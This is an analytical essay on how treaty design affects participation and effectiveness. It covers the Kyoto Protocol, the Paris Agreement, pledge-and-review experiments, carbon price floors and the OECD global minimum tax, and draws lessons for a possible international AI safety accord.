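*Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway 2007) is about the decision to join a treaty rather than reservations, but it helps explain which states would want reservations. Hathaway argues that a state's willingness to commit depends largely on whether domestic institutions will enforce the treaty, and on side effects of membership such as other governments' reactions. A government that controls its courts risks little by accepting the full text, while one with independent courts has to expect lawsuits.

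If that is right, ratifying a treaty without conditions can signal less commitment than ratifying it with reservations, and counting members does not reveal the difference. It also suggests that some governments will ask for their own law to count because they expect to have to obey the accord, though others will ask in order to avoid obeying it. Reservations leave both groups to judge themselves, while a recognition test might distinguish between them.

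### Membership and results

Many states can join a treaty without achieving its purpose. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the research on whether treaties work. Hoffman explained on the website Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records. The statistical synthesis used the 82 better ones.

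Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country has ratified, as the treaty with the most harmful effects, including a rise in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences if they break them.

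The synthesis has its own weaknesses. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic. A Z-statistic rises with the size of the study as well as the size of the effect, so it is a poor guide to how much good a treaty did. An average for a whole field can also hide one treaty that worked, and some fields have too little rigorous research to show a benefit even if there was one.

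The study compared mechanisms for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed likely to make treaties more effective. Audits of national AI regulators would count as oversight, so on this evidence they would achieve little unless a bad result had consequences. Aviation audits and money-laundering reviews likewise matter partly because other countries act on bad results.

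Poirier and Hoffman also report that studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. They think negotiating and signing may change how governments behave. Alternatively, a government may sign because it has already decided to change its policy, in which case the change would have happened without the treaty.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

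Studies of participation face the same difficulty. A treaty's design influences which states join, but the expected membership also influences the design. Governments often loosen a text because they expect others to refuse a stricter one. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a finished text generally reflects the compromises needed to satisfy every major participant.

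In a hypothetical set of 200 treaties, half deal with easy subjects and half with hard ones. On both kinds of subject, treaties with a common floor attract more members than treaties with a uniform text, but drafters mostly use a common floor for hard subjects.

| | Uniform text | Common floor |
|---|---|---|
| Easy subjects | 80 treaties, 150 members each | 20 treaties, 160 members each |
| Hard subjects | 20 treaties, 40 members each | 80 treaties, 60 members each |
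| Average membership | 128 | 80 |

The floor adds 10 members on easy subjects and 20 on hard ones, yet comparing simple averages makes it appear to reduce membership by 48. The comparison can also overstate the floor's benefit, if drafters who fear that states will refuse to join adopt a floor and also make it less strict.

Researchers can correct for how difficult a treaty's subject is if they can measure that difficulty, but much of it comes from domestic politics and is hard to observe. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, found that the mix of industries in a country's economy strongly predicts the design of its trade agreements. The same industries presumably lobby over whether the country joins. Researchers who left them out could easily mistake their influence for an effect of the treaty's text.

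Some of the most useful cases are missing from the data, because talks that collapse when negotiators insist on a uniform text leave no treaty to count. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between depth and participation may be stronger at the bargaining stage, which they did not study. They think they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter governments from joining, because negotiators may already have weakened those obligations to attract members.

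The very large figure for assistance to developing countries probably reflects the opposite error. Negotiators include assistance in treaties they want poor countries to join, and those treaties would have had a wide membership anyway. The treaties the researchers use to illustrate their coding include a European convention on transporting animals and a convention run from the UN's regional commission for Europe. Few African governments would have considered ratifying the animal transport convention, with or without assistance. Aid may well attract members, but it is hard to believe that it increases their number more than sevenfold.

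The researchers offer two defences. First, they argue that ratifications would vary less if bargaining had already adapted every treaty to what governments would accept. This rules out perfect adaptation, but partial adaptation would still bias the results. Second, they repeated the analysis for separate groups of countries by income, population and type of government, and the main findings held. That makes it less likely that powerful states' bargaining fully explains the findings, but it doesn't account for differences between treaties that affect all countries alike, such as how difficult their subjects are.

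### A better test

The usual remedy is to find a factor that changed a treaty's design and could have affected membership only through that change. Bernauer and colleagues would have needed one for each of eight design features, which they considered impossible, but a study of national implementation alone would need only one.

Suppose a treaty prescribes one set of procedures for all members until a court, in an unrelated case, rules that it must also accept equivalent national laws. The required level of strictness stays the same. Researchers could then divide the countries still outside into those with their own law on the subject and those without one, since the change should matter mostly to the first group. Say that 10% of the countries with a law joined in the three years before the ruling and 30% in the three years after it, while the figures for countries without a law were 8% and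 12%. The estimated effect of accepting national laws would be

(30 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 16 percentage points.

Subtracting the second group's increase removes the effect of anything that made the treaty more attractive to all countries, such as a new scientific finding. The estimate would still be wrong if something else drew in countries with their own laws at the same time, for instance a trade deal among rich states.

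Such a ruling may never come, but researchers could improve the evidence in other ways using ordinary treaties. They could record how far each country's law fell below the required level before the country decided whether to join, which would separate the effect of a treaty's strictness from the effect of its design. They could study abandoned drafts as well as finished treaties. They could also show officials or legislators descriptions of an accord, randomly vary whether national laws count, and ask which versions they would support. Survey answers are not binding, but random variation would remove the selection problem, as it does in laboratory experiments on pledges.

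### Applying the results to AI

The studies of environmental treaties count every ratification equally, which is a poor measure for frontier AI because most development takes place in two countries. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* instead weights each member by the size of its economy. Nearly every state belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, but the convention scores only 0.714 out of 1 because the United States does not. The equivalent measure for AI is coverage, which would fall much further without the United States.

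An average over 211 treaties is also a weak guide to what the United States and China will do. If numerical targets reduced an AI accord's membership by 30%, the missing countries might all lack a frontier developer, or they might include China. Assistance had its strongest effect among the poorest countries, so help with drafting laws and testing models could bring in states with hardly any AI regulation, but it would give the United States or China little reason to join.

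Treaties on global public goods had about 45% fewer ratifications than those on clearly domestic matters. This result has nothing to do with treaty design, but it may matter more than most of the others. Preventing an AI catastrophe is a global public good, since outsiders benefit too, so an AI accord may have trouble attracting members however its drafters treat national laws. The UN climate convention, which also deals with a global public good, is a partial exception. It had 170 ratifications in the data, compared with a predicted 118, but it imposed few specific obligations.

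The membership totals also took years or decades to build up, while a frontier model can be out of date within months. Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, explains that environmental agreements are slow to update because parties with different interests have to reach consensus and many developing countries lack money to carry out new duties. An AI accord with few members might move faster. Poirier and Hoffman report tentative evidence that treaties also achieve more when fewer countries negotiate them, perhaps because a large group has to weaken the text to satisfy everyone.

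Drafters could also let a majority of members tighten the floor instead of requiring consensus, if governments would join on those terms. Bernauer and colleagues expected countries to prefer treaties that gave every member a veto, but found no significant difference in ratifications between treaties with and without one. The treaties they studied seldom covered a technology as important to military and economic power as frontier AI, so the United States and China might still insist on a veto.

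## From assigned targets to national pledges in climate agreements

The move from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement is the best-known case of governments loosening a treaty's design to bring in more states. Kyoto, adopted in 1997, set binding emission limits for industrialised countries but left them free to meet those limits through whatever domestic laws they liked. Paris, adopted in 2015, kept that freedom and also let every country choose its own target. Almost every country now has one, so supporters of flexible AI accords can point to Paris as a success, but neither treaty sets a common floor.

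### Who joined and who accepted a target

Both treaties have nearly universal membership. Kyoto has 192 parties, counting the EU, and Paris had 195 until the United States left in January 2026. They differ in what their members accepted. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, counts 37 countries with binding targets under Kyoto, which were meant to cut their emissions by 5% on average from 1990 levels. China, India and the other developing countries joined without emissions limits.

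| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 192 | 194 |
| Countries with binding targets | 37 in the first period (2008–2012) | None |
| Share of world emissions under binding targets | Roughly a quarter in 2010; about 15% in the second period (2013–2020) | None |
| Share of world emissions under any national target | The same | More than four-fifths |

The rise from 37 countries to nearly 200 overstates what flexibility achieved. Kyoto exempted developing countries, so nobody knows how many of them would have accepted a negotiated target if developed countries had insisted on one. Several had also become much bigger emitters by 2015, which gave other countries more reason to want them included.

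Even Kyoto's targets were only partly assigned. According to *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017), negotiators considered at least ten formulas for sharing out the cuts and could not agree on any, so each country submitted its own target, ranging from an 8% cut to a 10% increase. Harstad cites a different account, in which the United States accepted a 7% cut, much more than it had wanted, in return for concessions from others. Both accounts may be right, since countries can bargain hard over their targets before submitting them.

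The United States signed Kyoto in 1998, but President Bush announced in March 2001 that he would not ratify it. The country joined Paris in 2016, left on 4 November 2020, rejoined on 19 February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. Paris's looser design probably helped bring the United States in, but it did not prevent either withdrawal.

Canada is the only country to have withdrawn from Kyoto. It gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later. Its target was 6% below 1990 levels, but its emissions were far above them, and leaving let it avoid a formal finding that it had missed the target. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but took no target for the second period, although Cramton and colleagues write that they left too. The amendment that created the second period entered into force on that period's last day, 31 December 2020.

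### How a country makes a pledge

The Paris Agreement requires each party to prepare a "nationally determined contribution", submit it and replace it every five years. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but a party has no legal duty to achieve what it pledges.

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes the review. Each country reports its emissions and progress. Technical experts check the report and identify areas for improvement, and the country then joins a discussion with other governments, which the agreement calls "facilitative". Separately, the parties periodically assess whether all the pledges together are enough, and the next of these stocktakes is due in 2028. No one can reject a pledge or order a country to raise it at any stage.

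Many parties have failed even to submit their pledges on time. The latest round was due in February 2025, but by late September only 60 parties, accounting for 63% of world emissions, had submitted new targets for 2035, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025). By the end of August 2026, 154 had done so and about 40 had not, according to National Herald's *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035* (2026).

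The pledges are also hard to compare. In the first round, the EU promised a 40% cut from 1990 levels and Canada a 30% cut from 2005 levels. Russia promised a cut of 25 to 30% from 1990 levels, but its emissions had already fallen by about that much when Soviet industry collapsed. A pledge like Russia's counts as participation even though it requires almost no further cuts.

The Paris Agreement sets a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, but it doesn't divide that goal into duties for individual countries. Without such a common floor, an examiner had no basis for telling Russia that its pledge fell short. A similar AI accord might commit its members to preventing catastrophic loss of control and let each government choose its own deadline for incident reports. A government that chose a year would still be in good standing, though the others could complain.

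### What the pledges add up to

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with what the Paris goal requires. Its October 2026 report projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments fully carry out their pledges and then keep up similar efforts, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would be about 2.1°C if governments also met their long-term net-zero targets, and 2.8°C under current policies.

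World emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to keep overshoot of the 1.5°C goal to the minimum UNEP considers possible. The pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

The outlook is worse than it was a year earlier, when UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming under the pledges. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), one of the 2026 report's co-authors attributes the change to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. The gap between pledges and policies seemed to narrow largely because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge.

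Projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025), so there has been some progress since. It is hard to know how much of that progress is due to the agreement, because solar and wind power became much cheaper over the same years.

### A model in which looser bargaining does better

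Harstad offers an explanation of how an agreement with weaker bargaining could still cut emissions more. In his model every country gains from every other country's cuts, and a country's own cuts get more expensive the deeper they go. Let *w* be the weight that a country gives to the other members' interests when it settles its target. Under Kyoto-style bargaining, in which each concession depends on the others, *w* is close to 1. Under pledge and review it is smaller, because a country can set its number without anyone's consent. With *n* members, each one's cut beyond what it would have made without a treaty is

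x = w(n − 1)·α/β,

where α is the benefit of a unit cut to each other country and β measures how fast costs rise.

If membership is fixed, a smaller *w* is worse. When α/β is 1, for example, ten members each cut 9 units if *w* = 1 but only 2.25 if *w* = ¼.

But a smaller *w* also makes membership less costly. A country joins only if the extra cuts that others make because it has joined are worth more to it than its own extra cuts cost. In the model this holds as long as

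n ≤ 1 + 2/w.

With *w* = 1, the coalition has three members, each cutting 2 units, for a total of 6. With *w* = ¼, it has nine members, and the total is 18. Each member still cuts 2 units because the larger membership exactly offsets the smaller weight. But if costs rise more steeply than Harstad assumes, each pledge shrinks as the coalition grows.

Kyoto-style bargaining can still be better if enough countries are committed to taking part under any rules. EU members, for example, cannot easily opt out of an environmental agreement on their own. Harstad sets *w* at 1/97 for Paris, the value at which the model predicts 195 members, and at 1 for Kyoto. With these values, the committed countries prefer Kyoto's rules if there are 37 of them and Paris's if there are 28 or fewer. Countries outside the committed group would keep the Kyoto rules for longer, which fits developing countries' wish to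 continue with Kyoto.

The model fits the history well, but this is weaker support than it seems, because Harstad chose *w* to produce the membership that Paris had. Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, use a related model and reach a conclusion much less favourable to Paris. They also find that the Paris coalition is larger, but in many of the economies they consider, no country is worse off under Kyoto than under Paris and at least one is better off.

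The countries in Harstad's model are also nearly identical, so every new member cuts its own emissions, whereas most new members of an AI accord would have no frontier developers to restrain.

### Whether review raises contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the review itself with 195 students in Germany, split into groups of five. Each student had five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. For every chip contributed, each member of the group received 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Above 50, the probability of that loss fell steadily to zero at 100.

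Each chip beyond the 50th was worth 45 cents to every player, 40 cents of which came from the lower risk of disaster. It was therefore worth €2.25 to the group, but giving a red chip cost its owner €1. The group did best if everyone gave all their chips, even though each player was best off giving none.

The students chose a group target, made individual pledges, and then contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In some groups the students also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient. They did this after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

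Review raised the students' proposed targets and pledges, but its effect on contributions was less clear. When review came after the pledges or at the end, proposals for the group target rose by about 13 chips, from roughly 79. Pledges rose too, though some of those differences were only weakly significant. Contributions barely changed when review came after the pledges or between the rounds. When it came at the end, they were 19% higher than without review, a borderline significant difference, and the average risk of disaster fell from 84% to 62%, a large reduction if it is real. Since those grades arrived after all the contributions, any effect must have come from students expecting to be graded.

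Students who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot did not always give a lot. One or two free riders were usually enough to spoil a group's result, because the others saw the low contributions and cut their own in the second round. Only 11 of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, enough for a better than even chance of avoiding the loss.

Other experiments on pledge and review have been more encouraging, apparently because people who would cooperate if others did can use pledges to find out safely whether others will. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that the procedure did harm, so they would keep it, but they want governments to combine it with other measures.

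Real governments may respond to public criticism more than anonymous students do. But the students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, which would be hard to arrange for frontier AI.

### Negotiating one minimum instead

In October 2015, shortly before the Paris conference, MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft argued in *Nature* that countries should negotiate one commitment for everybody, and they used a simple game to explain why. *Global Carbon Pricing* reprints the article.

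Ten players have $10 each. Whatever they put in a common pot is doubled and shared equally, so a player who puts in $1 gets back 20 cents. If everyone pledges separately, a selfish player pledges nothing. But if a referee makes all ten contribute the amount of the lowest pledge, a player who raises that pledge by $1 pays $1 more and gets back $2, because the other nine also pay $1 more. Pledging the full $10 is also safe, since nobody has to pay more than the lowest pledge. Even selfish players should therefore pledge everything, and each ends up with $20.

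Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested this idea in a Munich laboratory with 500 participants. In the main experiment, groups of four decided whether to join a negotiation and then how much to invest in a shared project. Members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the project. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as in Paris. Others had to agree unanimously on a separate figure for each member, as the Kyoto negotiators tried to do. A third set negotiated a common floor, which was one minimum for all participants, set by the lowest proposal, that members could exceed.

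In the table, investment is a percentage of the level that would have been best for the group as a whole.

| What the players negotiated | Joined the negotiation (enforced version) | Investment when commitments were enforced | Investment when they were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate figure for each member | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 82% | 83% | 52% |

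When a contract bound the players, the common minimum produced nearly twice as much investment as individual commitments. Even without enforcement, it did better than individual commitments or jointly negotiated separate figures did with enforcement. The separate figures did badly mainly because only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement. In another version, where all four players were alike and had an obvious figure to settle on, the two kinds of joint commitment did about equally well, at 57% and 58%.

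Players who could choose their own commitment joined no more often than players who had to accept a shared minimum, which counts against the view that this freedom attracts members. The common floor did better because the commitments under it were deeper.

However, the experiment made a common floor unusually attractive. Its least interested players received 0.4 units for each unit that anyone invested. If all four players invested one more unit, each of these players invested 1 and received 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so even they had a reason to want a higher minimum. If one player had received only 0.2 per unit, it would have invested 1 and received 0.8. It would therefore have proposed a minimum of zero, which under the rules would have become the minimum for everyone. A government that thinks the danger from AI is slight, or that expects to win an AI race, might be in that position.

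Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise this problem. They write that among 192 countries some will always be unwilling, and that a minimum set by the least willing would prevent any cooperation. They suggest that the United States, Europe, China and Japan might first agree among themselves and use incentives to bring in others later.

The experiment also provides no direct evidence about national implementation, since the players had no laws or regulators of their own. It compares a common floor with individual pledges and with tailored targets, but not with an equally strict uniform text.

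### A carbon price as a common floor

MacKay and his co-authors propose that countries commit to a minimum carbon price. Each country would ensure that emitting a tonne of greenhouse gas costs at least the agreed amount on average. It could use a tax, a market in emission permits, existing fossil-fuel taxes or a mix of these, and it would keep the revenue. Countries could also set a higher price. The proposal is, in almost every respect, a common floor with national implementation.

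Countries willing to take part would set the price by supermajority vote. A fund would compensate poorer countries, and its payments would rise with the price, so they would have a reason to vote for a higher one.

One advantage is that negotiators would have to agree on only one number. Caps on emissions require a different number for each country. According to the paper, that approach failed partly because developing countries feared that caps would limit their growth. They thought it fair to give every person in the world an equal right to emit, but rich countries would then have had to buy enormous quantities of permits from poor ones.

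The proposal would still need a recognition test, because a government could introduce a carbon tax of $30 a tonne and cut its fuel duty by the same amount, leaving drivers paying what they paid before. In the same book, Ian Parry of the International Monetary Fund lists changes in other energy taxes and subsidies among the practical problems, though he thinks they are manageable.

Cramton and colleagues also predicted that pledge and review would make countries less ambitious over time, as the more generous ones noticed that others were free riding. So far this has not clearly happened. Projected warming is lower than in 2015, but it rose again in the latest report, and the second-largest emitter has left the agreement.

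### Whether the major emitters would have accepted it

One reply is that the biggest emitters would have refused any common commitment worth having. The American case provides good evidence for this. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also binding developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. At the Paris conference, American negotiators insisted on replacing "shall" with "should" in the clause on developed countries' emission targets, partly because a legal duty to meet a target might have required the Senate's consent.

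A carbon price would have avoided some of these objections, because it would also have applied to China and India and would not have required Americans to buy permits from abroad. But Congress has never adopted a national carbon price, and Australia repealed its own in 2014. Letting governments choose between a tax and a permit market does not help much if voters dislike both.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of Paris. The United States could choose any target it wanted under that agreement, with no penalty for missing it, and still left twice. In return for giving up a common minimum, the other parties got just under nine years of American membership in two separate spells. With a carbon-price floor, they might have got less, or they might have built a smaller agreement that lost less when the United States changed its policy. Governments kept the idea of a price floor off the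 agenda of the UN negotiations, so neither possibility was tested there.

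## The global minimum tax and other penalties for staying out

The global minimum tax is the closest working precedent for an AI accord that sets a common floor, counts national laws toward it and penalizes countries that stay out. A country that stays out of the tax can lose revenue to the countries that joined, whereas the United States left the Paris Agreement twice without penalty.

In October 2021 more than 135 governments agreed, in talks under the OECD and the G20, that multinational companies with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. No treaty imposes the tax, so each government has to pass its own law. Each can keep any ordinary corporate tax rate, but any top-up to 15% has to follow the same detailed method for calculating profit and tax. KPMG's *Patchwork or platform* describes the original rules as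 "largely uniform".

### How the top-up works

Suppose a company earns a profit of 100 in a host country that taxes it at 5%. The company pays 5, which is 10 less than the 15% minimum requires. GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) sets out the order in which three national taxes can collect the missing 10. The host country can collect it first if it has a *qualified domestic minimum top-up tax*, meaning a top-up tax that meets the common standard. If it has none, the country of the group's parent company can collect the 10 under an *income inclusion rule*. If that country doesn't collect it either, other countries where the group operates can divide the 10 among themselves under an *undertaxed profits rule*.

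| Host's choice | Do other states collect? | Host receives | Other states receive | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 5%, no top-up | Yes | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Keeps 5%, no top-up | No | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Keeps 5%, adds its own top-up | They have nothing left to collect | 15 | 0 | 15 |

If other states collect a top-up, the company pays 15 whatever the host does, so the host can add its own top-up and gain 10 without giving the company a new reason to leave. If they don't, the host's top-up triples the company's bill, and the company may move.

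Let *q* be the share of the missing tax that other states would collect. Adopting the top-up then raises the company's cost by

10(1 − q).

The extra cost is 8 at *q* = 0.2 and 1 at *q* = 0.9. Each state that starts collecting the tax makes it safer for the next low-tax host to adopt it.

This penalty is also more credible than most. Barrett objected that sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, but here the country that applies the penalty receives the money.

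The example leaves out an important exemption. The real rules exclude some profit in proportion to the company's payroll and physical assets in the host country. If 40 of the 100 were exempt, the top-up would be

(15% − 5%) × (100 − 40) = 6,

and the company would pay 11 in total. A low-tax country with real factories can therefore keep some of its advantage, while one that only hosts profits on paper loses nearly all of it.

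### Why low-tax states adopted it

Ireland kept its 12.5% corporate tax rate and added a domestic top-up tax that only large groups pay. The government expects the top-up to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) finds that many other countries did something similar. Hungary kept its 9% rate, and Bulgaria and Qatar kept their 10% rates, but all three added a domestic top-up tax. Of the 33 countries and territories with a headline rate below 15% in 2021, 16 had a domestic top-up tax by 2026. Bermuda, which had no corporate tax, introduced one at 15% that applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold.

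Israel's finance ministry makes almost the same argument as the worked example. The standard corporate rate there is 23%, but many multinationals have paid between 6% and 12%. Globes' *Finance C'ttee deadlock endangers Israel's status as R&D hub* explains that if Israel doesn't collect the difference up to 15%, the parent company's country will. The law took effect at the start of 2026, but an unrelated dispute held up its application for months, even though the government had a clear interest in joining. In September the regulations needed to apply the law were still stuck in a parliamentary committee, because opposition members wanted tax relief for donations to several hundred charities in return for their votes.

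The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands, however, kept their zero rates and adopted none of the minimum tax rules. Koch and colleagues point out that refusing can be the best strategy if no other state would tax the profits, meaning *q* is close to zero in the example.

Some adopters also comply with the floor but return part of the tax to companies through credits. Suppose a company has a profit of 100, pays tax of 15 and receives a tax credit of 5. If the credit counts as a tax cut, the company's rate is 10% and it owes a top-up of 5, which cancels the credit. Certain refundable credits count as income instead. The rate is then 15 ÷ 105, or about 14.3%, the top-up is only 0.75, and the company keeps 4.25 of the 5. Singapore has redesigned several credits to qualify for this treatment, and Bermuda introduced new credits soon after its 15% tax.

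### Endorsing and legislating

Governments could endorse the 2021 statement without promising to adopt the tax. According to OECD Pillars' *Pillar Two Implementation*, members of the group that negotiated it need not apply the rules themselves but must let other members apply them. In effect, more than 135 governments consented to the penalty for staying out.

Far fewer have legislated. Koch and colleagues had data on 218 jurisdictions and found that 63 had at least one of the three taxes by 2026.

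| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up | 35 | 54 | 62 |
| Income inclusion rule | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Undertaxed profits rule | 0 | 31 | 33 |

Later counts are similar. GGI Global Alliance counts more than 60 countries as of August 2026. Michel (2026), a tax specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, counts about 55 of the original 140 in a critical article, *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*. On any of these counts, fewer than half of the governments that endorsed the tax have enacted it. The United States, China and India are among those that have not.

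The tax has had some effect where it applies. Leigh Thomas reported for Reuters that the OECD estimates it raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts. The OECD (2026) compared companies just above the revenue threshold with companies just below it, and found that effective tax rates rose for the companies covered, with no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. Michel fairly objects that one year is too short to see a fall in investment. He also notes that the revenue is well below the OECD's earlier forecasts, partly because those assumed that nearly every country would adopt the tax.

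Until now governments have mostly judged for themselves whether their laws meet the standard. In September 2026 they agreed on a framework for peer review, which Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* describes. A country could try to avoid the floor by taxing a company only if another country would otherwise collect a top-up from it, but under the same package such taxes will generally not count towards the 15%. An AI accord would face a similar problem if a government required safety tests only for models that developers planned to sell in member countries.

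### The American exemption

The Biden administration supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never adopted the tax. On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared in an executive order that the agreement had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then proposed section 899, a "revenge tax" on countries that applied the top-up to American companies.

The G7 governments settled the dispute in June 2025. According to *The implications of G7 agreement on the global minimum tax* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the United States dropped its threat and the others agreed to a "side-by-side" system that would partly protect American companies. On 5 January 2026 the wider group, by then 147 countries and jurisdictions, approved the details.

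Groups with an American parent company are now exempt from other countries' income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), the official reason is that existing American law taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Host countries can still charge American companies their domestic top-ups. In the first example, an American company would still pay 15 if the host had adopted a top-up. If the host had not, only the United States could collect the missing 10.

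The American rules are weaker. Milin and Georges explain in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the United States taxes its companies' foreign profits as a single total, at 12.6 to 14%, while the common rules apply 15% in each country separately. If the American company earns another 100 in a country that taxes it at 25%, it pays 5 + 25 = 30 on total profits of 200, an average of 15%. The United States therefore adds no tax, and the profit in the low-tax country stays taxed at 5%.

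Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but the conditions closely follow American law. A country needs a headline rate of at least 20%, a domestic minimum tax on large companies and a tax on their foreign income. Its system must also present "no material risk" of an effective rate below 15%. Only the United States has qualified so far, and Milin and Georges doubt that it meets this last requirement. Koch and colleagues cite a report that Brazil has also asked for an exemption.

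In practice, the other governments therefore wrote the recognition test to fit a law they had already agreed to accept. The same could easily happen with an AI accord if the United States passed a federal law and then asked for a floor that the law already met.

### A rescue or a hole in the floor

Supporters of the arrangement believe it rescued the global minimum tax, and Dom (2026), in *How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe’s tax incentives*, reports that this view is widespread. Many observers had expected the whole tax to collapse, according to *How pillar two survived political shock*, by the British accountancy body ICAEW. But the domestic top-up taxes survived, and the United States accepted that low-tax hosts may charge American companies 15%. Bruegel reports that most former tax havens have now adopted the minimum tax.

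American companies could lose their exemption if the United States cut its headline tax rate below 20% or weakened its minimum taxes. The arrangement required no new American law, so its depth for the United States was zero at the start, but it may discourage later tax cuts. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) notes that the members will review the arrangement by 2029.

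Critics say the side-by-side package leaves a gap in the minimum tax. Irish law firm Matheson's *Side-by-side… until it isn’t* argues that the package gives ground to tax competition and weakens enforcement. The undertaxed profits rule was supposed to tax whatever the other two taxes missed, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* considers it materially weaker now that it cannot apply to American groups.

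The exemption also changes the incentive for low-tax hosts. Suppose half of a host's low-taxed profit belongs to European groups and half to American groups whose average foreign rate is already high enough to satisfy the United States. The host can still add its top-up safely for the European groups, because their *q* is still 1, but *q* has fallen to 0 for the American groups, so the same top-up raises their tax from 5 to 15 and may drive them away. A host that depends mainly on American companies might now prefer to stay out.

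Michel thinks the exemption did little damage. The OECD's estimate of the rise in effective tax rates was larger when it left American companies out of the sample, and he takes this as a sign that American law already taxed them adequately. But the data are from 2024, when a separate, temporary exemption shielded most American companies from the full rules. The data therefore cannot show how much those companies would have paid once the temporary exemption ended.

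The view that the deal rescued the tax is more convincing for the near future, because the domestic top-ups are still in force and raising money. In the longer term, the critics may be right. Milin and Georges, who partly agree with both sides, prefer the deal to a collapse of the tax or a trade war. They also worry about a new, more generous exemption for tax incentives, which any country can use. It could do more damage than the American exemption because it lowers the floor for everyone.

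### Whether the penalty or the flexibility brings states in

The global minimum tax combined a penalty for staying out with the freedom for governments to keep their own rates, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. But the penalty seems to have mattered more. Low-tax countries could always have charged multinationals 15%, but they did so in large numbers only when other countries were about to collect the money instead.

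The taxes that jurisdictions chose fit this explanation. By 2026, 62 jurisdictions had the domestic top-up, which keeps revenue at home, but only 33 had the undertaxed profits rule, which helps enforce the floor against others. The Bahamas, Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates adopted only the domestic tax, which protected them from the penalty but left its enforcement to others.

Malta changed its law without adopting any of the three taxes. Its headline rate is 35%, but shareholders can reclaim up to six-sevenths of the tax, which can reduce the effective rate to as little as 5%. EU law allows Malta to postpone the minimum tax, yet in September 2025 it introduced an optional final rate of 15% with no refund. Koch and colleagues think Malta wanted to stay competitive while limiting the revenue it would lose to other countries.

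They also tested the effect of other countries' choices statistically, using 104 countries. When the share of a country's ten largest investors with an income inclusion rule was 10 percentage points higher, the country was about 7.7 points more likely to have a domestic top-up, which is what the penalty should produce. They found no similar effect for the undertaxed profits rule, so the threat of taxation by a parent company's government seems to matter more than the threat of taxation by other governments.

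Some of the correlation would arise from EU membership alone, because EU law requires most member states to adopt the taxes and EU countries invest heavily in one another. The paper does not mention EU membership among its explanatory variables. EU law also accounts for much of the overall uptake, since only eight of the 26 OECD countries with all three taxes are outside the EU. An ordinary international accord has no comparable power to make its members legislate.

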